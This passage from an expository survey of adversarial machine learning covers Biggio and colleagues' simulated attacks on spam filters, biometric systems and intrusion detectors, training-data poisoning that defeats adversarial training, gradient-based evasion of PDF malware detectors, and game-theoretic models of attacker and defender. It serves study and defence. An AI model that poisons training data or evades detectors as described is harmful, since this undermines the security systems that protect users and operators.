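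This adversary knew every weight, so the curves show a worst case. Still, 50 words is not much protection, because a spammer can add 50 ordinary words to a sales pitch without changing the pitch.

The biometric experiment tested the common belief that a login system that checks both face and fingerprint is safer than one that checks either alone, because an impostor would have to fake both. Biggio and colleagues used matching scores for 517 people from a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) data set. Each person had one genuine score per trait and 516 impostor scores. They trained the system on 80% of the data. It combined the two scores by estimating how much more likely they were to come from the genuine user than from an impostor.

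The adversary knew whom she wanted to impersonate and which biometric traits the system used, but not how it combined them, and she could fake one trait. Biggio and colleagues simulated a perfect fake, rather than making a physical one, by replacing the impostor's score for that trait with a genuine user's score.

The system was set to accept 90% of genuine attempts and wrongly accept 0.1% of impostor attempts. A perfect fake face raised this false acceptance rate to 10%, and a perfect fake fingerprint raised it to about 70%.

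One fake trait can be enough to fool the system because of how it combined scores. It treated the two traits as independent and multiplied their likelihood ratios. As an invented example, suppose a fake fingerprint produces a score 10,000 times as likely to come from the genuine user as from an impostor, while the impostor's own face produces a score 50 times as likely to come from an impostor. The product is 200 in favour of the genuine user, so a system with a threshold of 100 accepts the impostor. The rule is sensible if impostors present their own fingerprints, as all the impostors in the training data did.

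Biggio and colleagues admit that assuming a perfect fake may be too pessimistic. Real fakes would probably score lower, so the 0.70 figure applies only to an exact replica. Still, the experiment shows that an adversary does not always need to fake both traits.

In the intrusion-detection experiment, the adversary poisoned the training data. The detector learned what normal network traffic looks like and raised an alarm at anything unusual. It represented each packet by how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurred in it. The designer had to choose a parameter γ, which controls how closely the detector's model of normal traffic follows the individual training packets. The experiment compared γ = 0.5 with γ = 0.01.

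The training set was 20,000 legitimate packets that a web server received on one day, and the test set was 20,000 from the next day plus 205 malicious packets. Such a detector updates itself on live traffic, so an adversary can send it packets to learn from. She shuffles the bytes of the intrusion she is planning. The shuffled packet is harmless and attracts no attention, but it has the same byte counts as the real intrusion.

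Without an attack, the detector with γ = 0.5 looked slightly better than the one with γ = 0.01. It fell behind once about 1% of the training data (roughly 200 packets) was poisoned. The detector with γ = 0.01 hardly changed until the poisoned share passed 30%, and then got worse very slowly. With γ = 0.5, the detector treated a small region around each training packet as normal, even if the packet was poisoned, while γ = 0.01 smoothed these small regions away.

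Biggio and colleagues picked these two values of γ to show the problem clearly. Their experiment proves that an ordinary test can favour a fragile setting, but it does not measure how often this happens.

### Stage 4: the designer develops a countermeasure

In the spam and intrusion experiments, the countermeasure was to choose a different model. Biggio and colleagues also list filtering suspicious samples out of the training data, using features that are harder to manipulate (such as inexact matching of misspelled words), adding sensors that check whether a fingerprint comes from a live finger, and training on simulated attack samples. They treat the design of secure classifiers as a separate problem that their method does not solve.

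Biggio and Roli describe an older idea of spreading a linear filter's weight more evenly over many words. Suppose a spam message contains ten suspicious words and the bias is −3. In one filter, two of the words weigh 4 each and the other eight weigh 0.25 each. In another, all ten weigh 1 each. Both filters give the message a score of 7. To get below 0, the spammer has to disguise two words in the first filter but eight in the second.

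The designer develops a countermeasure only if the simulated attack has a relevant impact, and no experiment can determine what counts as relevant. Biggio and colleagues conclude that γ = 0.5 is suitable only if the designer considers it unrealistic for an adversary to supply more than 1% of the training data. It seems easy to send 200 packets to a detector that trains on traffic from the open internet, but a designer whose detector trains on an isolated factory network might reasonably keep γ = 0.5 because it is slightly more accurate.

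### What the designer gains

Biggio, Fumera and Roli claim that anticipating attacks improves security by "delaying each step of the reactive arms race", because the adversary needs more time, skill and resources to find a new weakness. The system should therefore stay useful for longer, with less supervision. They do not say that it will stop attacks, and Roli and colleagues present the proactive cycle as an addition to the reactive one. They also state that the approach "does not account for unknown or changing aspects of the adversary".

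The earlier formula L/(L + A) gives some idea of how much delay a designer would need. With a response time L of 48 hours and a search time A of 2 hours, spam got through 96% of the time. To reduce this to 50% without responding faster, the designer would have to make the spammer's search last 48 hours, or 24 times as long.

None of the three experiments measured such a delay or involved a real adversary. The spam curves show how many words were changed, not how long the changes took. A spammer who knows all the weights can compute 50 changes about as fast as 5, so a sturdier filter makes her message less readable but doesn't slow her down much. It does slow down a spammer who has to discover useful words by probing, since she needs to find more of them. The argument for delay is therefore plausible for adversaries with limited knowledge, but it is an untested assumption in these experiments.

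### Attacks outside the model

The spam experiment covered an adversary who changes words. According to Biggio and Roli, spammers started putting their text inside images instead in 2005. A filter that processes only text finds none of its vocabulary in such a message. The invented filter above gives the message a score of −1.0, which is the bias alone, and lets it through.

A curve for this filter would have been incomplete, and also misleading because its horizontal axis counts changed words, which no longer reflect the spammer's effort. Moving a sales pitch of 60 suspicious words into a picture counts as 60 changes, which looks like a lot of work, but it is a single trick that she can apply to every message she sends.

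A designer can also describe the adversary correctly but simulate her badly. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and attacked it themselves. They reported, as quoted by Biggio and Roli, that the most aggressive evasion they could think of succeeded for only 0.025% of the malicious files. They suspected that the detector was robust because it was nonlinear (it did not just add up weighted features), which would make it hard for an adversary to work out which features to change.

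This turned out to be wrong, because their attack was suited to a linear detector. Biggio and other researchers, including Šrndić and Laskov, then devised an attack that follows the gradient of the detector's score, changing the features in the direction that lowers the score fastest. It evaded nonlinear detectors too, and Šrndić and Laskov later used it to show that PDF detectors of this kind were vulnerable.

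For a linear filter, the word-by-word procedure in stage 2 finds the best possible attack, so the curve shows the worst case for that adversary model. For most other detectors, nobody can compute the best attack. The designer uses the best one they can think of, and the real adversary may think of a better one. A poor result in a security evaluation is therefore stronger evidence than a good one.

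Biggio and Roli accept that designers can model only the unknowns they are aware of, and that unforeseen attacks remain an open problem. They suggest that systems should detect inputs unlike anything in their training data and refer them to a person for a decision. This check might well flag a picture-only email, but the shuffled packets in the intrusion experiment got past an anomaly detector by becoming part of its training data.

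### An adversary who also plans ahead

The adversary can also run a proactive cycle. *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2023) studied an adversary who expects the designer to use adversarial training, in which the learner trains on inputs altered to mislead it. Researchers already knew that this defence weakens many poisoning attacks.

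This adversary wants the finished model to misclassify one particular image as a class she chooses. She can see all the training images and make faint changes to a small share of them, but she cannot change their labels and does not know which type of network the designer will use. She first imitates the designer by training her own robust model on clean data. Then she alters her share of the images so that training on them changes a model's parameters in nearly the same direction as training on the target image with the wrong label would.

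An existing attack called Witches' Brew used the same idea but assumed ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it succeeded 95% of the time against ordinary training and never against adversarial training. The new attack succeeded against adversarial training in 62.5% of trials while changing the same share of the training images, 4%, by the same maximum amount per pixel. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, Witches' Brew succeeded in 32.5% of trials against adversarial training and the new attack in 97.5%, with only 0.5% of the images poisoned.

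The defence brought the benefits that Biggio, Fumera and Roli promise from anticipating attacks. It stopped an attack that had nearly always worked and made more work for the adversary, who now had to train a robust model before she could start. However, an adversary who knew which defence to expect could still get past it.

Her forecast could also be wrong. The success rates above are for designers who used the same type of network the adversary had practised on. When the designer used a different type, the new attack never changed the model's answer for the original target image on either data set, though it sometimes did when the target image was also altered. The new attack was also worse against a designer who used no special defence, succeeding 40% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 95% for Witches' Brew. Preparing for one opponent had made the adversary weaker against another,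 and designers who anticipate attacks have the same problem.

Zhang and colleagues propose that the adversary list the training methods a designer might use, devise an attack for each, then revise and repeat. She could then divide her poisoned images among several attacks, so that the designer needs several defences at once. They call the contest endless and do not claim that she would win for good, since the designer can anticipate these attacks in turn and she cannot revise her poisoned data after releasing it.

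A designer at stage 1 should therefore assume that the adversary knows both the current system and the planned countermeasure. The evaluation then has to include an adaptive attack, meaning one made for the specific defence.

### Guidance since 2025

Official guidance has begun to use the same vocabulary. In March 2025, NIST published the final version of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks and countermeasures by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025). It classifies attacks by the adversary's goals, capabilities and knowledge, which are the three parts of the 2014 adversary model. It also classifies them by the type of system, predictive or generative, and by the stage of the system's life at which the attack takes place.

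These additions widen stage 1. A spam filter is a predictive system, and the 2014 method concerns the data such a system trains on or makes predictions about. Vassilev and colleagues also include supply-chain attacks, such as a tampered model that a designer obtains from someone else, and a separate kind of violation for generative systems, in which people misuse the system's abilities. A designer can check whether a system is exposed to each attack in their index. This makes the designer less likely to overlook a known attack, but it can't help with one that nobody has thought of.

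The taxonomy does not specify when an attack's impact matters, and Vassilev and colleagues make no recommendation on how much risk is acceptable because they consider this specific to each application. NIST describes the guidelines as voluntary, so nobody is obliged to simulate attacks. It intends them mainly for people who design, develop, deploy, evaluate and govern AI systems. Their stated purpose is to give later standards and practice guides a common language.

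Some of that later work is under way. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems COSAiS* (2025), a project to adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI, lists the taxonomy as its directly related publication. The related projects listed by NIST (2026) include Dioptra, a software platform for testing how trustworthy AI systems are, and a series of challenges that test detectors of poisoned models. Both provide ways of running tests, so they come closer to stages 2 and 3 than the taxonomy does. NIST has also drafted a Cyber AI Profile, one of whose three focus areas is the security of AI system components, and invited comments on the preliminary draft until 30 January 2026. Participants were still discussing the profile's proposed priorities on 28 April, according to the agenda of NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026).

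## Why security is modelled as a repeated game

A designer who simulates attacks has to decide how many moves to simulate. In the three experiments by Biggio and colleagues, the simulation ended after the adversary moved once and the designer chose a countermeasure. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can also model the adversary's reply, the designer's answer to it, and every later move.

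### Four premises

The case for a repeated game rests on four premises:

1. The adversary's best move depends on the defence that the designer has deployed.
2. The designer's best defence depends on the attack that the adversary makes.
3. Both can move again.
4. Each learns from earlier rounds.

The first premise explains, as noted earlier, why a single test on fixed data cannot measure security. The second adds that the designer cannot choose the best filter without some forecast of the attack. Neither shows that the game has to repeat, since a designer could simulate one attack, prepare one response and stop. The third and fourth premises support the stronger claim that a defence may look good after one exchange but do badly over many.

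### A game with two kinds of spam

Suppose a mail provider can check either the text or the attached image of each message, but not both. A spammer can put her sales pitch in either one. The provider loses 1 if it misses a text spam, 0.6 if it misses an image spam, and 0 if it catches the spam. For now, we assume that the spammer gains exactly what the provider loses, which makes this a zero-sum game.

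| | Spammer sends text | Spammer sends an image |
|---|---|---|
| **Filter checks text** | 0 | 0.6 |
| **Filter checks images** | 1 | 0 |

A player's best response is the move that serves them best, given the other player's current move. If the filter checks text, the spammer's best response is to send images. The designer's best response is then to check images, so the spammer goes back to text, the designer goes back to checking text, and the cycle repeats forever.

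A designer who has to pick one check and keep it should check text. The spammer will then send images, and the designer will lose 0.6 per message, compared with 1 if the filter always checked images.

The designer can do better by choosing at random for each message. Let p be the probability that the filter checks the text. A text spam then costs the provider 1 − p on average, and an image spam costs 0.6p. The spammer will send whichever costs more, so the designer should make the two equal:

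1 − p = 0.6p, which gives p = 1/1.6 = 0.625

Both kinds of spam now cost 0.375 on average, and the spammer cannot raise the loss by switching between them.

The spammer can do the same calculation. If she sends text with probability q, a filter that checks text loses 0.6(1 − q) and one that checks images loses q. The two losses are equal at q = 0.375, where the loss is again 0.375. She sends text, the more damaging kind, less often because the filter checks for it more often.

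This pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. None of the four boxes in the table is an equilibrium, because in each one a player would gain by switching. The game reaches equilibrium only when both players randomise.

The designer can publish the 0.625 probability of checking text without losing anything, as long as the choice for each message stays secret. If the spammer could predict that choice, she would send an image whenever the filter was about to check text, and text whenever it was about to check images. The average loss would be 0.625 × 0.6 + 0.375 × 1 = 0.75, which is worse than always checking text. A filter that alternates in a regular pattern gains nothing by alternating, because the spammer can predict its choices.

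### Objections to the premises

Many spammers never study the filter, which seems to undermine the first premise. Dalvi and colleagues concede that standard game theory gives no guidance on playing against a bad player. A careless spammer does no harm to a designer who uses the equilibrium strategy, since the loss is 0.375 whatever the spammer sends. But the designer could do better. If spammers send text 90% of the time out of habit, always checking text reduces the loss to 0.06 per message.

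Some models describe such imperfect opponents directly. Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, in *Learning to Play Stackelberg Security Games*, review one in which the attacker is more likely to choose an option the more she values it, but does not always choose the best. In another, train passengers deciding whether to buy a ticket estimate the risk of being caught from the patrols of the last few days, and different passengers remember different numbers of days. These opponents still respond to the defence, but less exactly than under the first premise.

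The second premise raises a different problem, because the designer can't forecast an attack without knowing what the spammer earns from it. Assuming that she gains whatever the provider loses is safe but can be too pessimistic. Suppose a text spam that gets through earns her 1 but an image spam earns her only 0.3, because few people buy from a picture. The designer can then check text with probability 0.75. Text spam earns her 0.25 on average and image spam 0.225, so she sends text, and the provider loses 0.25 instead of the 0.375 it would lose under the pessimistic strategy. However, if the designer has guessed wrong and image spam earns the spammer 0.4, she sends images and the provider loses 0.45, which is more than it would have lost under the pessimistic strategy.

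Repeated play lets the defender test a guess about what the attacker values. Blum and colleagues study security games in which a defender announces the probability that each target is guarded, and the attacker then picks a target. In one example, a single guard protects two targets. One type of attacker values both equally, while the other cares only about the first. If the guard covers the first target with probability 2/3, the first type attacks the second target and the other type attacks the first, so one attack reveals the type. With more targets and no list of possible types, the defender can still find a nearly optimal strategy by observing a number of attacks that grows only polynomially with the number of targets.

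However, learning the attacker's type can be too risky. In a second example, one type would attack a target whose loss would be enormous, unless that target was heavily guarded. Blum and colleagues show that the defender should then assume it faces the worse type in every round, even though a single experiment would reveal the attacker's type.

The third premise refers to "both" players, but a mail provider faces thousands of senders. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) treats all of them, honest and abusive, as one player. This keeps the mathematics manageable but leaves out differences between attackers. *A survey of game theoretic approach for adversarial machine learning* (Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi) describes models with several types of adversary, some of whom alter their data heavily and others only mildly. Finding the best defence against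 an opponent of uncertain type is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time.

A defender can still get a guarantee on its regret, which is how much worse it did over many rounds than the best single fixed strategy would have done. Blum and colleagues describe a method for a defender who faces attackers of k known types in any order and learns each attacker's type after the attack. The defender doesn't need to predict who will attack next, and its total regret over T rounds grows no faster than the square root of T, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

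The fourth premise fails when the designer never sees the attacks. Seeing only part of an attack slows learning but doesn't prevent it. If the designer sees which target was attacked but not who attacked it, the guaranteed bound on total regret grows as T<sup>2/3</sup> instead of T<sup>1/2</sup>, so halving the bound on average regret takes eight times as many rounds instead of four times as many. A designer who observes nothing cannot learn at all, while the spammer still sees which of her test messages arrive. That designer can only use a strategy that needs no observations, such as checking text with probability 0.625.

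### One response by each side

Formal models differ in how many of these moves they allow. Dalvi and colleagues gave each player one response. The designer first trains an ordinary naive Bayes filter on untampered mail. The adversary, who knows this filter, finds the lowest-cost set of changes that gets each spam message through, and makes them if a delivered message is worth more to her than the changes cost. The designer, who knows how she decides, then builds a second filter that accounts for her changes.

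The second filter works backwards from the message it receives. If A(x) is the message into which the adversary turns an original spam message x, the probability of seeing x′ among spam after her changes is

P<sub>A</sub>(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every x for which A(x) = x′

For example, the message "cheap meeting" may be spam that originally read "cheap" before the adversary added an innocent word. The second filter accounts for that possibility, so it rates "cheap meeting" as more likely to be spam. It rates "cheap" alone as less likely to be spam, since this adversary would not have sent that word by itself.

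Dalvi and colleagues tested the idea on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The adversary lost 1 point for each word she added and gained 20 for each spam message delivered, so she could add up to 20 words to a message without a net loss. When blocking a legitimate message was penalised ten times as heavily as missing a spam message, the ordinary filter missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages and all 481 after the adversary added words. The second filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the adversary replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 spam messages and the second filter missed 164.

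In these results, the adversary did exactly what the second filter expected, and the designer knew her costs. Barreno and colleagues point out that the model keeps the designer one step ahead, because the adversary responds to the first filter and never sees the second. They add that if the adversary changes nothing, the second filter misclassifies some messages that the first would have classified correctly, such as an undisguised "cheap".

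Dalvi and colleagues also let the game continue. In each round, the adversary trained her own naive Bayes model on the current filter's decisions and attacked that model, and the designer then responded. The two sides never reached an equilibrium, and the designer's average result alternated between two values, for much the same reason as in the game with two kinds of spam. The adversary added the most innocent words she could find, which made them common in spam, so the next filter stopped treating them as innocent. She then dropped them, they became innocent again, and she returned to them a round later.

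The designer could avoid this oscillation by playing an equilibrium, but computing one is usually impractical. Five features that are each present or absent give 32 possible messages and about 4.3 billion ways to sort them into two classes, and each extra feature squares the number of ways. Dalvi and colleagues proved that an equilibrium exists when every change either has the same cost or is impossible, but they left the general case open.

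### The designer commits first

A spammer can test a filter before sending her campaign, so the two players do not move at the same time. In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a move, and the follower sees it before choosing. The example in which the designer checked text with probability 0.75 was a Stackelberg game. Brückner and Scheffer apply the same order of moves to learning, with the designer as leader.

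Let w be the parameters of the designer's model and D′ the training data as the adversary would alter them. The adversary's cost has two parts: what she loses when the model scores her messages as spam, and what it costs her to change them. If R(w) is the set of alterations that minimise her total cost once she knows w, the designer solves

min<sub>w</sub> max<sub>D′ ∈ R(w)</sub> C(w, D′)

where C is the designer's own cost. The designer considers only alterations that are best for the adversary, and the maximum assumes the least favourable one if several are equally good for her. This is one optimisation problem nested inside another. Such problems are NP-hard even when every part is linear, so Brückner and Scheffer solve special cases.

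Brückner and Scheffer do not use a Nash equilibrium because playing one is guaranteed to be safe for the designer only if the adversary plays it too, there is only one equilibrium, and the adversary knows nothing about the model before acting. A spammer who can probe the filter violates the last condition. Other researchers let the adversary move first, but Brückner and Scheffer object that the adversary would then reveal future changes before the designer commits to a model.

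They tested their method on four collections of email. They trained filters on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the oldest 4,000 in each collection, repeated this 20 times, and measured performance on later mail in order of arrival. Their best version assumes that the adversary dislikes high spam scores but gains little by lowering a score that is already low. It was significantly better than an ordinary support vector machine in 69 statistical comparisons across the later periods and worse in 6. Compared with a filter based on a Nash equilibrium, it was better in 16 and worse in 14. The Stackelberg filters needed much more computing time than the ordinary ones, and their advantage shrank as the training set grew.

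These tests cover several years of real changes in spam, which simulated attacks cannot do. But the spammers wrote their messages without seeing these filters, so they were not responding to them as the follower in a Stackelberg game would. The small difference between the Stackelberg and Nash filters is therefore weak evidence about the value of committing first. The model also ends after the adversary's response, so it cannot represent a designer who plans to retrain next month or an adversary who holds back an attack until then.

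### Adversarial training

If the adversary's only aim is to maximise the designer's loss, the Stackelberg problem becomes simpler. Brückner and Scheffer derive this special case, which has the form now familiar as adversarial training. Leaving out a term that keeps the weights small, the designer solves

min<sub>w</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> max<sub>x′<sub>i</sub> ∈ S(x<sub>i</sub>)</sub> ℓ(f<sub>w</sub>(x′<sub>i</sub>), y<sub>i</sub>)

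Here x<sub>i</sub> is a training example with the correct label y<sub>i</sub>, S(x<sub>i</sub>) is the set of altered versions the adversary can produce, and f<sub>w</sub> is the model's score. The loss ℓ grows as the score gets worse. The inner maximum is the adversary's move and the outer minimum is the designer's.

The earlier word-weighing filter gave "cheap pills" a score of 2.5. A common loss for spam is 1 minus the score, or 0 if the score is above 1, so this message has a loss of 0 in ordinary training. If the adversary may change one word, the lowest score she can reach is 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.5. If she may change two, the lowest score is −1.3 and the loss is 2.3. Adversarial training adjusts the filter's weights to reduce these larger losses.

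The computer alternates between the two moves, finding the worst alteration of each example for the current weights and then changing the weights slightly to reduce the resulting loss. This resembles a fast arms race, except that the simulated adversary is limited only by S and does not remember earlier rounds or plan for later ones. Training also ends with one fixed model. A real adversary can study that model for months and may make changes outside S, as spammers did when they moved their text into pictures.

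The designer has to decide how large S should be. Zhou and colleagues tested support vector machines designed to resist two kinds of adversary. One could move a malicious example anywhere within the valid range of the features, while the other could change it only as far as it remained useful to her. Designing for the first adversary made the classifier less accurate when real attacks were mild, whereas designing for the second worked well against both mild and severe attacks.

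### The repeated learning game

Barreno and colleagues treat the sequence described earlier, from the designer's choice of algorithm to the adversary's data, as a game in which each side moves once. In the repeated version, they play this game many times. Each side tries to minimise its total cost over all rounds and can use everything revealed in earlier rounds.

They then suggest a way for the designer to play. The designer keeps several classifiers, called experts, which might have different security properties, and combines their verdicts. In each round:

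1. The designer updates the rule for combining the experts.
2. The adversary chooses the distribution from which the next message comes.
3. Each expert classifies the message, and the designer's rule turns the verdicts into one decision.
4. The designer learns the correct label and pays the cost of any error.

The adversary may change her strategy in every round. In some versions of this game, the designer can combine the experts using a rule whose average regret approaches zero. The combination then does almost as well as the best single expert, and the designer doesn't need to know in advance which expert that is. *Playing to Learn Better* (Dasgupta, Collins and McCarrick, 2020) also models adversarial learning as a repeated game for a learner with several classifiers.

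Blum and colleagues describe a simple rule that works for the game with two kinds of spam. The designer starts each check with a weight of 1 and chooses between them with probabilities proportional to their weights. After each message, the designer multiplies each weight by 1 − ε times the loss that the check would have caused, where ε is a small number that sets the learning speed. With ε = 0.5, a text spam message reduces the weight of the image check to 0.5 and raises the probability of checking text from 0.5 to 0.67. If an image spam message follows, the weight of the text check falls to 0.7 and the probability of checking text falls to 0.58.

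A smaller ε slows the movement of the probabilities and strengthens the guarantee. The total expected loss is at most (1 + ε) times the loss of the best fixed check in hindsight, plus (ln 2)/ε. Whatever mixture the spammer sends, one of the two fixed checks would have lost no more than 0.375 per message. Over 10,000 spam messages, with ε = 0.0083, the designer's expected loss is therefore at most about 0.39 per message. This is close to the equilibrium result, and the designer achieves it without computing the equilibrium or knowing what the spammer earns.

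This guarantee requires the designer to find out what kind of spam each message was, including the ones the filter missed. The benchmark is also only as good as the experts, so if both checks miss a new kind of spam, it gets through even though the designer has no regret. Barreno and colleagues suggest adding a new expert when an attack succeeds, which brings back the delay of the reactive cycle.

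This kind of regret also evaluates the best expert on the attacks that actually happened, but the adversary would have attacked differently if the designer had used that expert alone. For example, always checking text may look excellent against last month's mail, but it would fail as soon as spammers noticed. The security games of Blum and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the defender's result with what a fixed strategy would have achieved if every attacker had responded to it. However, each attacker in these games considers only the current round.

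### When repetition matters

Repeated models are harder to solve and apply than a single worst-case test, so designers need a reason to use them. Biggio and colleagues judged in 2014 that the few theoretical models of adversarial classification did not yet give designers practical guidelines or tools.

Repeating the game sometimes adds nothing. In the zero-sum game with known payoffs, checking text with probability 0.625 in every round gives the best guarantee available, whether there is one round or a million. Repetition also adds nothing when a model classifies correctly under every change the adversary can make, because her second attempt will fail like her first. It adds little when the adversary, such as a thief who wants to unlock one phone, needs only one success, unless she learns from failed attempts.

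The clearest reason to model security over many rounds is that a designer can learn from earlier ones. A designer who notices that spammers send text out of habit can cut the loss from 0.375 to 0.06, a reduction that no designer would find through worst-case analysis.

Delay also changes the result. Suppose the designer and the spammer keep going round the cycle, with the designer taking time L to respond to each switch and the spammer taking time A to make the next. The provider loses 0.6 or 1 while the designer is responding and nothing while the spammer is, so the average loss is 0.8 × L/(L + A). With the earlier figures of 48 hours for the designer and 2 for the spammer, the average loss is 0.77, and the provider would have done better to check text all along. If the designer needs only 1 hour and the spammer 2, the loss is 0.27, which is lower than at the equilibrium. A single worst-case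 calculation leaves out these delays, so it cannot distinguish the two cases.

Changing a defence can itself be expensive. Suppose the provider must use one check for a whole day, and the spammer picks one kind of spam for the day without knowing the check. If the provider chooses at random with p = 0.625, the check changes on about 47% of days. If each change costs more than 0.48, where a full day of missed text spam costs 1, the total is higher than 0.6 and the provider should check text every day. Keeping each randomly chosen check for several days would save money, but a spammer who knew yesterday's check could then predict today's.

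When moves have a cost, players must decide when to act. *Adaptive Learning for Moving Target defence* (2025) models defences that keep changing a system's configuration as a game in which players cannot fully observe the system's state. Under certain conditions, an optimal strategy is to change action once the estimated probability of a particular state reaches a threshold. The analysis assumes fixed costs, but the threshold result also holds for changing costs if the net rewards keep the same structure.

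In *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Response Against Dynamic Attackers*, Hammar and Stadler (2025) reach a similar result for a defender who must decide when to respond to an intrusion while the attacker adapts. They prove that the best responses have threshold properties and compute strategies by fictitious play, in which each player responds to the other's average past behaviour. In the game with two kinds of spam, players using fictitious play still switch moves endlessly, but the shares of the two moves approach 0.625 and 0.375. Hammar and Stadler's algorithm outperformed a state-of-the-art alternative for their use case. They evaluated it in a simulator and on a digital twin, a virtual copy of an IT system, so the adaptive attacker was also a program.

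Secrecy also changes over time. In a one-shot model, the adversary either knows the filter or doesn't, whereas a real adversary learns it gradually. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, prove that if a designer can efficiently learn a type of classifier from data, an adversary who sees enough of its decisions can efficiently learn a close copy. The adversary has the same kind of learning problem as the designer, but hers is easier in one respect because some classifier of that type fits her data perfectly.

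Randomisation slows the adversary down only if the designer's classifiers disagree. Suppose the designer switches at random between two classifiers that disagree on a share Δ of messages, using the first with probability p. Vorobeychik and Li show that the adversary's best copy is wrong on a share Δ × min(p, 1 − p). If the classifiers disagree on 6% of messages and the designer uses each half the time, the copy is wrong on 3%. Two accurate classifiers can't disagree often, so randomising between them hides little. In experiments with spam filters, the benefit faded as the designer trained on more data, because the two classifiers became more alike. Randomisation helped much more in the game with two kinds of spam, where each check caught exactly what the other missed.

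Vorobeychik and Li also found that the designer should usually either choose between the classifiers with a fair coin or not randomise at all. Suppose the classifiers have error rates of 5% and 2% and disagree 6% of the time. If confusing the adversary matters as much as accuracy, the coin is better because the 6% disagreement outweighs the 3-point difference in accuracy. If accuracy matters three times as much as confusion, the designer should always use the better classifier. The figure of 0.625 in the earlier game came from a different objective, which was to minimise the damage from spam without rewarding the adversary's confusion for its own sake.

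### Adversaries who exploit a learning defender

The fourth premise also applies to the adversary, who can learn how the designer learns. A natural way to update a defence is to choose whatever would have worked best on all past data, a rule known as follow-the-leader. A designer who retrains on all old mail does something close to this. In the game with two kinds of spam, the designer would add up the losses each check would have led to so far and use the check with the lower total.

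Because the designer chooses each check from past losses, a spammer who keeps the same tally knows which check comes next and sends the other kind of spam, so the filter misses every message. Each miss adds to the total of the check in use until the other check has the lower total, so the designer keeps switching and the totals stay close together. In the long run, 37.5% of the spammer's messages are text and 62.5% are images. The provider loses 0.75 per message, which is twice what either fixed check would have lost on the same mail and more than 0.6, the most it could lose by always checking text.

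*Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) studies this weakness theoretically in larger games. It constructs a sequence of attacks that misleads a follow-the-leader defender. Two types of attacker appear with varying intensity, and the sequence keeps the total payoffs of two defensive strategies almost equal for most rounds. The defender's regret then grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the average regret per round does not shrink. A baseline performed better than the paper's own algorithm in some of the experiments.

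An adversary can also accept poor results for a while to train the defender. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies a player who behaves one way to shape an opponent's expectations and then switches to profit from them. The opponent's behaviour depends only on how often the player has made each move. A spammer might send only images for weeks until the filter concentrates on images, then launch a large text campaign. The attackers in Blum and colleagues' security games could not do this, because they always made the best move for the current round. A more patient adversary may therefore mislead a defender who infers an attacker's payoffs from its choices.

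More sophisticated learning does not remove the problem. *Omniscient Attacker in Stochastic Security Games with Interdependent Nodes* (Arslantas, Donmez and colleagues, 2025) considers a defender of critical infrastructure who uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts behaviour by trial and error to earn more reward. The attacker knows everything, including how the defender learns, and uses that knowledge to plan. In the experiments, this attacker could significantly outperform a naive defender. However, an omniscient attacker is a worst case, and the experiments used a simplified model of how parts of a network influence one another.

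When attacker and defender both learn, their strategies may not settle. *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (2025) describes them as two coupled learning processes, each adjusting its strategy slightly after every round of noisy feedback. The equilibria of the game correspond to points where the average adjustment is zero. Whether play returns to such a point after a disturbance depends on the learning rules as well as the payoffs, so finding an equilibrium does not show that real players would reach it.

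Planning a deception can be hard, which gives the designer some protection. Ahmadi and colleagues found exact methods for the adversary when there are few possible moves or the opponent has a short memory. But they proved that against an opponent who follows the leader in a large game, it is NP-hard to get within any constant factor of the best possible result. That proof concerns the hardest cases, and a particular system may still be easy to deceive, as in the game with two kinds of spam, where the spammer only had to keep a running tally.

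## Whether reacting can do as well as anticipating

In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (2009; journal version 2012), Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a defender who only reacts can do almost as well as the best defence anyone could have planned in advance. Their result challenged experts' usual advice that security managers look for weaknesses before attackers find them. Many experts dismiss reacting as short-sighted bug-chasing. Biggio, Fumera and Roli also favoured anticipation, arguing that it delays each step of the arms race.

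Their defender is a manager who protects a company's computers, not the designer of a classifier. But this manager learns from attacks much as the mail provider did when it adjusted the weights of its two checks after each spam message, so the result is also relevant to learning systems.

### A budget spread over an attack graph

An attack graph is a map of the ways into a system. Each point is a state, such as "the attacker controls the web server", and each edge is a step from one state to another. An attack is a path that starts outside the system. Each state has a reward equal to its value to the attacker, and the payoff of an attack is the sum of the rewards along its path.

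The defender has a fixed budget B, such as the working hours of a security team, and spends an amount d(e) on each edge e. Some edges expose more to the attacker and are harder to defend. Barth and colleagues call this exposure the attack surface, w(e), and compare it to the width of a hallway: a wider hallway takes more bricks to wall up to the same height. An attack a costs the attacker

cost(a, d) = Σ d(e)/w(e), summed over the edges on its path.

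The return on attack is the payoff divided by this cost. The defender tries to keep the return low, hoping that an attacker who earns too little will go elsewhere.

In one example from Barth and colleagues, the attacker can break into a web server (reward 1, attack surface 1) and from there into a database (reward 9, attack surface 1/9). If the defender has a budget of 2 and spends 1 on protecting each, attacking the web server alone yields 1 and costs 1, while going on to the database yields 10 and costs 1 + 9 = 10, so the attacker's return is 1 either way. If the defender spends the whole budget on the web server, the full attack costs only 2 and the return rises to 5. If the defender spends it all on the database, the attacker can take the web server at no cost.

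This model assumes that the defender's spending raises the attacker's costs but never keeps her out, and it doesn't count the harm she does to the defender. A defender who makes attacks expensive therefore scores well even if one attack ruins the company.

### Moving the budget towards attacks

The game repeats, and each round has four steps:

1. The defender divides the budget among the edges.
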